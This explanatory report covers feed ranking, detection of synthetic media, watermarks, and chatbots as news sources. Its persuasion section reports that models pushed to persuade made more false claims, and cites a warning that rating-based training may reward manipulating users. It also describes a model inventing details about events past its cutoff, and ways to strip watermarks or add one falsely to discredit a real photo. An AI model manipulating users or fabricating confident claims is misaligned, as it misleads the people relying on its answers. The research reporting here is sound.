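Sceptics point out that few people see much false content. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the exposure to fake news sources. In Li and Gao's election data, posts linking to unreliable sites got, on average, a third as many views as posts linking to reliable ones.

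Sceptics also argue that people mostly choose what they see. Research on Google and YouTube has found little sign of "filter bubbles", in which algorithms seal people off from views they dislike. On X, ranking slightly raised the share of conservative posts among the political posts in Democrats' feeds, from 5 per cent in chronological feeds to 9 per cent in ranked ones. Both shares were low largely because of whom Democrats had chosen to follow.

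These are strong arguments that ranking does not lead the average user to believe obvious falsehoods. But the argument from choice is weaker than it looks, because in Gauthier's experiment ranking affected whom people chose to follow.

Counting only fake news sites also misses most of what misleads people. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied posts about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. A mainstream newspaper's story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination reached nearly 55 million people, more than six times the audience of all the posts fact-checkers had flagged as false. The death was real, but the headline suggested that the vaccine caused it, which nobody had established. The researchers estimated that unflagged posts casting doubt on vaccines did far more to reduce vaccination than the flagged ones. Counting fake news sites would also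 have missed the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach both groups, since both use the same platform and read posts by the same writers. If those writers have learned to provoke because provocation earns replies, both groups see more of it. Writers do seem to have learned this. Mick reports that in November X added labels for posts that try to draw replies, and that, according to X's description of the label, such posts get no credit for those replies.

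Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. That's plausible, but they couldn't test it. Ecker and colleagues claim more broadly that algorithmic amplification and influencers help groups build "alternative realities" together. Experiments that change one person's feed at a time can't confirm or refute this.

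### What this means for posts about AI

None of these experiments tested what people learned about AI, so any conclusion about AI has to be extrapolated from research on politics and health. Kunihiro Miyazaki and colleagues analysed roughly three million tweets about generative AI, posted up to March 2023, and found that people in most occupations wrote about it positively, while illustrators were strongly negative. But the analysis doesn't show who saw the tweets or whether anyone learned from them.

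Some of the political findings probably apply to AI better than others. On X, people's opinions about recent events changed, but their party loyalty did not. Most people's opinions about AI are also recent, so feeds may influence them fairly easily. The effect on hostility should matter less as long as AI divides the parties less than most political subjects do, though the gap between liberals and conservatives on AI has been growing.

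The loss of news from the feed could matter less for AI than for politics, because many AI researchers post about their own work, and someone who follows them can learn of a result and the objections to it before a newspaper prints either. It could also matter more, because the feed doesn't attach corrections to the original claims. Thomas Bloom corrected the claim about the ten Erdős problems within days, but the feed ranks a correction like his as a separate post, and an explanation of what "open" means on a website will often draw fewer replies than the announcement of a historic breakthrough.

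Two people who join X on the same day to learn about AI could therefore end up with very different pictures of it. One might see a good thread by a researcher and follow the author, while the other sees the post about 66 hours and follows that account. If people respond to posts about AI as they did to posts about politics, both will still follow those accounts long after X has changed its ranking weights.

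## Does synthetic media leave people unable to tell what is true?

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. It can lead people to believe a fake, doubt something real, or stop trying to judge what is true. Reducing one of these mistakes can make another worse, because a person who doubts everything avoids being fooled by fakes but can't learn anything from a real video.

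### How well people spot AI content

Pooled results from before 2025 are mostly out of date, because the programs that make fakes have changed. Newer experiments on video vary widely. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used silent five-second clips of one person speaking, made with seven recent generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults silent everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) compared videos made from a written description with videos made by animating a still picture. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a test with deepfakes, realistic fakes that usually show a person saying or doing something they never did.

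| Experiment | AI videos judged correctly | Real videos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 63% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, from a description | 43% | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, from a picture | 79% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent. Accuracy also varies widely between generators. In Shykula's experiment, people called 77 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine fake, but only 25 per cent of those that a program called LTX 2.3 had animated from a picture, hardly more than the 24 per cent of real clips they called fake. Sarfraz's viewers had found animated pictures the easiest fakes to spot, which suggests that rules of thumb about one generator don't carry over to the next. Shykula's participants were about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities,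 and the general public might do worse.

Software can't yet reliably tell fakes from real clips. Shykula and colleagues tested nine existing detectors, all trained on older fakes. They measured how often each detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Each detector's average fell between 41 and 73 per cent. Retraining the best one on clips from a recent generator helped in one case, made almost no difference in another and made it worse in a third.

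People do better with faces. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 people judged 85 per cent of portraits correctly, although accuracy fell with age. Newer programs don't always make more convincing faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), people judged 75 to 82 per cent of single images correctly when the fakes came from GPT-5, whose pictures often looked too perfect, but only 57 to 58 per cent when they came from StyleGAN2, a program from 2020.

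How well people recognise AI-generated images depends heavily on which images researchers choose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked difficult Midjourney images, and people got only 54 per cent right. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58 per cent of AI images of everyday life and 40 per cent of those showing more unusual scenes.

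AI-generated voices are harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners could tell whether a voice was AI about 60 per cent of the time, but mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time. The second figure matters more for fraud, because a parent who gets a desperate phone call is wondering whether the caller is their daughter, not whether the voice is AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, partly because they often mistook human recordings for AI.

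Most people perform close to chance when they try to tell AI-written text from human writing. In one experiment covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-written academic passages and 64 per cent of human ones. Practice seems to help. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people who write with language models every day have identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

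People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Xue's participants expected to get 62 per cent right on average and did, but only because some people's overestimates cancelled out others' underestimates. The lowest-scoring quarter predicted 59 per cent and got 45, while the highest-scoring quarter predicted 64 and got 82. People who were too sure of their answers were also more willing to share the videos they believed were real.

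### What happens when most clips are real

Half the clips in most of these experiments were fake. Nobody knows the share in an ordinary feed, but it is probably much lower in most places. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 clips are fake, and viewers are right 60 per cent of the time about fake and real clips alike:

| | Fake clips | Real clips | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers call it fake | 30 | 380 | 410 |
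| Viewers call it real | 20 | 570 | 590 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The viewers flag 410 clips, but only 30 of those, or 7 per cent, are fake. In total, the viewers make 400 mistakes, while someone who believed every clip would make 50.

Now suppose a campaign tells people to distrust whatever they see online. It makes them readier to say "fake" but no better at telling the difference, so they catch 70 per cent of the fakes and reject 50 per cent of the real clips. They catch five more fakes and reject 95 more real clips. The campaign does good only if believing one fake is worse than rejecting nineteen true clips. In general, if b is the share of clips that are fake and the extra suspicion falls equally on both kinds, the number of true clips lost for each extra fake caught is

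(1 − b) / b

There are 19 real clips for every fake when 5 per cent of clips are fake, but only one when half are. An experiment in which half the clips are fake therefore makes suspicion look far less harmful than it is.

The figure of 380 wrongly flagged clips is probably too high for real life, since people who are scrolling don't examine every clip for signs of AI. But the nineteen-to-one trade-off doesn't depend on that number. Suspicion makes more sense for an unexpected call asking for money, because such calls are often fraudulent, the loss can be ruinous, and hanging up and ringing the person back takes a minute.

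Experiments support the worry about general warnings. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at recognising fake ones. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. An advance warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article. Correcting the article afterwards significantly reduced its influence.

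Training works better when it is specific to one program. When Guo's team taught people what to look for in GPT-5 faces, their accuracy on single images rose from 82 to 94 per cent. General training covering five programs made almost no difference for GPT-5, and it lowered accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, another recent program. The benefits of training had not significantly faded five months later. But the specific training prepared people for the one program they would be tested on, and people scrolling through a feed don't know which program made a picture.

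There is less evidence on whether people give up judging what is true. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom a deepfake of Barack Obama, and more of them were uncertain about it than believed it. Those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. But uncertainty is a sensible response to a single strange clip, and it becomes a problem only if people stop looking for an answer. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* reports interviews conducted in 2024 with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. They saw AI fakes partly as an old problem that had become cheaper to make, and partly as something new because the sound and pictures were so lifelike. But people who take part in two interviews about the news haven't given up on it, so the study can't show how many others have.

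### Blaming AI for real evidence

A person caught on camera can now say that the video is a deepfake, but this excuse only works on people who have heard of deepfakes. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called the advantage the excuse brings the "liar's dividend" and argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers".

Politicians have tried to dismiss real events as AI fabrications. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport, although many people there had filmed it. In September 2025 he told reporters that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

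Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. The politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

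Among people who had read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Among people who had watched the scandal on video, support rose significantly in only one of four tests, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. The same reply had produced no significant gain in February 2021.

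Claiming that a story was fake also worked better than apologising, but the researchers could show only that it worked at least as well as a plain denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from denying the story, which politicians did long before deepfakes existed. The replies didn't consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally didn't reduce trust in the media.

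The reassuring result for video may be out of date because the experiments came before today's video generators. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who called the video a deepfake scored 4.4 and 4.1, while those who apologised scored 3.0. People who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video was manipulated.

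This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because Grohmann's team had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for a drunken speech admits the drinking, so the gap could come from the damage an apology does. People's belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. An experiment that used current videos and compared silence, a plain denial and a deepfake claim would show how much of the dividend is due to AI.

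### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were plentiful before AI, and most people saw few of them. A larger supply changes little unless more people want such stories or someone finds a way to show them to more people. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they also argued that better-looking fakes may seem less authentic, and that tailoring messages to each person achieves little because most recipients don't pay attention to them.

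*Lawful but Awful* (2025), a paper on misinformation law, suggests that the quantity of disinformation may matter more than its quality. The sceptics have an answer to this for people who choose what they read, but it is weaker for someone searching for facts in the first hour of a disaster, when a large number of fakes can make the few real pictures hard to find.

Evidence from elections has mostly supported the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news report showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote. Nobody can know what share she would have won without the fake, and a close election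 might have gone differently.

Evidence from conflicts is more mixed. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an AI-generated picture of his arrest spread before any official photograph appeared. The arrest was real, so most people who believed the picture was genuine were still right about the main event. This fits the sceptics' emphasis on demand, since people wanted a picture before a real one was available.

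Two months later, during the war with Iran, people made the opposite mistake and took a real video for a fake. Amid rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, they pointed to what looked like a sixth finger in a video of him as proof that it was AI. He posted another video from a café and showed his hands, but some people called that one fake too. The case supports those who worry about synthetic media, but the danger it points to is that people will doubt real footage rather than believe fakes.

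Disasters show where the sceptics' argument is weakest. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, someone posted a picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, which was undamaged, and 32 services ran late. One cautious official was enough for the picture to cause delays, without a large audience or a public that wanted to believe it. Fraud can also succeed by deceiving one person. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. According to Bengio and colleagues, such criminal uses of AI are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

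The sceptics therefore seem right that fakes rarely change the minds of whole electorates. But their argument does not address people who have to act before checking, or the growing temptation to dismiss real evidence as fake.

### When the video is about AI

People also learn about AI from videos, which companies can stage without faking any images. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a live conversation about what it saw. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays before its replies. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots chatted with guests at a party, but people were operating them remotely for much of the event. Viewers who took either demonstration at face value overestimated what AI could do at the time.

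People can also mistake something real for a fake. In November 2025, the Chinese company Xpeng showed a humanoid robot that walked so naturally that many viewers thought there was a person inside. Staff cut open the covering of its leg on stage to show the machinery. Viewers who still weren't convinced would have underestimated what robots could do.

No experiment seems to have measured how often people make either mistake. Both are reasonable guesses from a video alone, because a real ability and a skilfully staged one look the same. A better test is whether outsiders can try the system themselves. Anyone can give a released chatbot a new problem, and a computer can check a proof, but a viewer can't ask a robot in a video to do something else.

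The rumour about Netanyahu's finger also shows public understanding lagging behind AI. Extra fingers were a common fault in AI pictures in 2022 and 2023, and people who still look for them are judging current generators by an old weakness. They will accept a modern fake with perfect hands, and may reject a real video because of a blurred frame.

### Provenance data, watermarks and labels

Instead of asking viewers to inspect every file, companies can attach evidence of where it came from. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records its origin and how people edited it. The main standard, C2PA, works like this:

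1. A camera or AI program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. Changing the file changes the hash.
2. It adds a statement of when and how it made the file, and signs both with a secret key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry for each change.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures and recalculates the hash. If they don't match, somebody has altered the file outside the system.

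Screenshots don't preserve provenance data, and many platforms strip it out. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. Signatures can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a user got a camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Even a valid signature shows only where a file came from, so a genuine photograph of an old flood will pass the check when someone presents it as today's.

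A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID changes a picture in tiny ways that people can't see but Google's software can detect. In the Maduro case, journalists used it to confirm that the arrest picture came from Google's AI.

One published method for watermarking text secretly divides the possible next tokens in half at every step and nudges the model towards the preferred half. Suppose 65 per cent of a text's tokens come from the preferred halves. In a 200-token text, that is 130 tokens, and a count at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-token text, it is 13 tokens, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. The method therefore can't reliably identify a short post as AI-generated.

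People can also remove watermarks. Rewording a text with another model weakens its watermark, and redrawing a picture with a second program can erase the watermark entirely. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off the step that adds one. A politician's supporters could also discredit a genuine photograph by running it through an AI editor that adds a watermark, then citing the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake.

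Labels can identify content as AI-generated, but people often misread them. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that, among nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons, labeling a headline AI-generated reduced belief in it, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Like general suspicion, these labels make people less likely to believe true stories.

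In other trials, labels had too little effect. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky warned people that a confession was deepfaked before showing it to them, and it still influenced many who believed the warning. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that policy arguments persuaded people equally well with or without an AI label. That may be reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

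Labelling some fakes can also make unlabelled items look more trustworthy, as Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 with warnings on false headlines. Some of this extra trust is reasonable. If platforms correctly labelled 40 of the 50 fakes in the earlier example, only 10 of the remaining 960 clips would be fake, or about 1 per cent instead of 5. But those 10 would probably include the most harmful fakes, because people who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to remove the mark.

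The European Union now requires both marks and labels. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark their output in a way computers can detect. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that passed this week. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

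It is too early to say whether the duties change what people believe. The duty to disclose deepfakes also doesn't apply to people acting privately, so someone who posts a fake picture of a broken bridge as a joke doesn't have to label it. A railway official checking the picture would have to rely on the generator's hidden mark, if it has survived and the official has the software to read it.

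## What changes when people get their explanations from chatbots?

Someone who doubts a picture or a headline can ask a chatbot about it. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 per cent ask them how reliable a news source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Forty-two per cent ask follow-up questions about a story, and 30 per cent have the chatbot make it easier to understand. A newspaper can't answer each reader's questions or adapt a story for each of them. But a reader who doesn't look beyond the chatbot's answer has seen only its account of the evidence.

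### Who asks chatbots, and who still visits the source

The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, though only 1 per cent called AI their main source. In a podcast on the results, it gave figures of 14 per cent for South Korea and 4 per cent for the United Kingdom, the lowest of any market surveyed, and described growth in the United States as stagnant. The heaviest users are young people and those who already follow the news closely. Chatbots therefore haven't yet reached many of the people who avoid the news, who might gain most from a simple explanation.

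AI summaries in search results reach far more people, because they appear without anyone having to choose them. Google says more than two billion people see its AI Overviews, short answers that appear above the search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 14 per cent of all searches but 65 per cent of those phrased as questions.

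People who see an AI summary visit fewer websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Part of this difference could come from the type of question, since Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a paragraph can answer. But a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, which avoids that problem, found that summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent without making users more satisfied.

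The Nation (Thailand)'s *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025, though AI may not be the only cause.

In 27 markets, 42 per cent of respondents who used chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Among all respondents, the share was 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for search engines, but only 9 per cent used chatbots for news. The click-through figures rely on people remembering and honestly reporting what they clicked.

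A summary can present a 2023 claim about what chatbots can't do as if it were current, and a reader who doesn't visit the source may miss the date.

### How often the answers are wrong

The largest test by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Thirty-one per cent had a serious problem with sources, such as a link that didn't support the claim, and 20 per cent had a serious problem with accuracy. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about a third.

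These broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and their journalists decided which problems counted as significant. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do. But the comparison between questions is informative whatever the journalists' standards. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Facts about AI also keep changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

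Accuracy has improved since then, at least on plain facts. On the BBC's own material, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC round of the test to 37 per cent. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using BBC stories published the same day. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 96 per cent right, and three others got at least 90. GPT-5 got 85 per cent, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.

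Those scores are close to a best case, because BBC stories are easy to find online and each question offered five answers to choose from. When the researchers removed the choices in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 per cent on average. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79 per cent, partly because the chatbots relied on English pages that gave different details.

The chatbots did worst on questions that contained a subtle mistake. Their accuracy on these ranged from 19 to 70 per cent, and one chatbot accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. The test used general news, but people make the same sort of mistake about AI. Someone might ask why AI stopped improving after GPT-5, for example, and a good answer has to begin by saying that it didn't.

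Xu and colleagues tested AI Overviews differently, by splitting them into 98,020 separate claims and comparing each with the pages cited for it. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims. Another 7 per cent didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though some of those may still have been true. If an overview makes ten claims and the errors are independent, the chance that its sources contradict at least one is

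1 − 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 34%

The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Overviews cited websites that were more credible than those in the ordinary results, but the quality of a source had little to do with whether the overview reported it faithfully.

### Why a chatbot may describe last year's AI

A language model learns from text collected before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Companies then spend months on further training and testing, and people may use the model for a year or more after that. *Re-Search* (2026), a paper from November, lists the cutoffs of models that its authors were still using:

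| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Age in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 15 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 16 months |
| Gemma-4-31B | January 2025 | 22 months |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | 29 months |

An old training cutoff can make a chatbot's explanation of AI outdated, though it does little harm to an answer about the French Revolution. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows about thirteenfold in the fifteen months after a cutoff. Without a search, GPT-5.4 would have no record of AI solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A model's training text also can't contain reviews of the finished model, so its account of what AI can do comes largely from what people wrote about earlier models.

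Users can't learn how old a model's knowledge is just by asking it. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, notes that they may state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after the real one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model denied having information about anything from November 2023 onwards. When the researchers told it its knowledge ended in that month, it produced details of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November.

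Chatbots can also give outdated information without anyone noticing. *LLMLagBench* describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated, less protective thresholds, with no sign of doubt. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that used to be right from answers that the model made up. Of the six older models it tested, Llama-2 had the earliest training cutoff and gave the most of both, partly because more had changed since its training.

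*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that a chatbot's training cutoff alone doesn't determine what it can report, because web search can fill in much of what happened later. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97 per cent to between 51 and 61 per cent. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent, so the models could still infer many answers about events after their cutoffs. A chatbot can therefore sound well informed about recent news without having seen any of it.

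But search helps only if the chatbot uses it and finds the right page. Over 70 per cent of the errors in Suzgun's test came from failures to find the right source. Those questions stated the date and were plainly about current events. A question such as "Can AI write a good novel?" contains no such hint, so a chatbot may answer it from memory. If it does search, years of old articles may rank above last month's. Some assistants in the EBU's study still named Francis as the pope weeks after Leo XIV's election, even though far more people report on a new pope than on a new benchmark result.

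None of these tests focused on AI itself. Researchers could ask current chatbots a few hundred questions about what AI can do, with search on and off, and compare the answers with the latest evidence. They could phrase half the questions without mentioning a date, as most people would.

### Persuasion

A chatbot that is trying to inform people can still give wrong or outdated answers. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) describes a wider danger, that AI could weaken humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper has 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Elizabeth Seger and Jonathan Stray. It names three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI. It argues that these probably make one another worse, a claim that is harder to test than any of the mechanisms separately.

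The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

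The same methods made the models less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A model told to produce as many facts as possible probably runs out of true ones. A listener impressed by the number of facts can't tell which ones are false, but the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

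Tailoring AI's arguments to each person mattered much less in Hackenburg's experiments, although people often fear it. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results from other studies, with some finding a gain of about 3 percentage points from personalisation and others finding little or none.

The effects may be smaller outside experiments, where people aren't paid to keep talking. In another 2025 study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people, which chatbot makers don't normally do. But Bengio and colleagues warn that training a model on people's ratings may unintentionally reward it for manipulating users.

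### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to save mental effort, such as storing telephone numbers instead of memorising them. It becomes a problem when people lose an ability they still need.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a study aid with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary version did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, where nobody had AI. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which teachers had helped to prepare. They did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. The harm therefore seems to come from being given answers rather than from AI in general.

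*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result from a series of randomised trials, in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work without it. Much of the earlier evidence was weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Michael Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Nobody has yet followed people for long enough to show whether years of using chatbots reduce their ability to reason.

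Whether people offload their beliefs matters more for public understanding. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term for cases such as accepting a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it, as opposed to working through reasons and comparisons the AI offers. John Hardwig's argument implies that offloading a belief can be rational if the person has good reason to think the source is reliable.

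People may also learn less deeply from a summary, even an accurate one. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had people research everyday topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a chatbot or ordinary web search, and then write advice for others. The chatbot users wrote shorter and less original advice, even when both groups had seen the same core facts.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when AI learns from people, people learn from the AI, and the next AI learns from what those people write or decide. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot created a small loop of this kind in an experiment published in 2024. They showed people sets of faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. People chose "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, although the correct share was half. An AI trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time. New participants who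 saw the AI's answers went from choosing "sad" 50 per cent of the time to about 56 per cent.

The AI had amplified a slight human bias, and people then adopted part of the larger bias. The experiment shows that a feedback loop between people and AI can amplify an error that nobody introduced deliberately, although judging faces for a few minutes is very different from judging the risks of a technology.

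AI can also make people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment with about 300 writers, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some of them story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the resulting stories better written and more enjoyable than those written without AI help, but the stories also resembled one another more. A public that gets its explanations from a few similar models could likewise lose variety, and with it some of the disagreement that exposes mistakes. Yang and colleagues think feedback loops between people and AI already make ideas more uniform and may later split people into separate groups. Suzgun and colleagues found an early sign of such a split when different chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same events.

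### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that other scientists haven't reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

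| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March–May 2024 | The team posts the blog posts and preprints |
| April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that treats it as real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the paper |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment, and several chatbots begin to give correct answers |

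Google's Gemini also blamed the condition on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these users had asked only about discoloured eyelids and never mentioned bixonimania. Copilot's reply came within about six weeks of the first blog post, which is almost certainly too soon for the story to have entered a model's training data, so Copilot probably found it by searching the web. Searching keeps a chatbot's answers up to date, but it also means the chatbot can repeat a new falsehood as soon as it appears online.

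*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes, and those with severe cases reported more screen time. Its discussion section called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fake preprints. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Cureus, 2026), says the paper had three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the retraction.

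Nobody has shown that a chatbot gave the researchers the reference. They might have found the preprint themselves and cited it without reading it, as researchers did long before AI. So two links in the loop are certain, from the web to the chatbots and from the fake preprint to the journal, but the link from the chatbots to the researchers is only a guess. Either way, the paper could have completed the loop, because for sixteen months a chatbot searching for bixonimania could have found a peer-reviewed article, which is much better evidence than a blog post.

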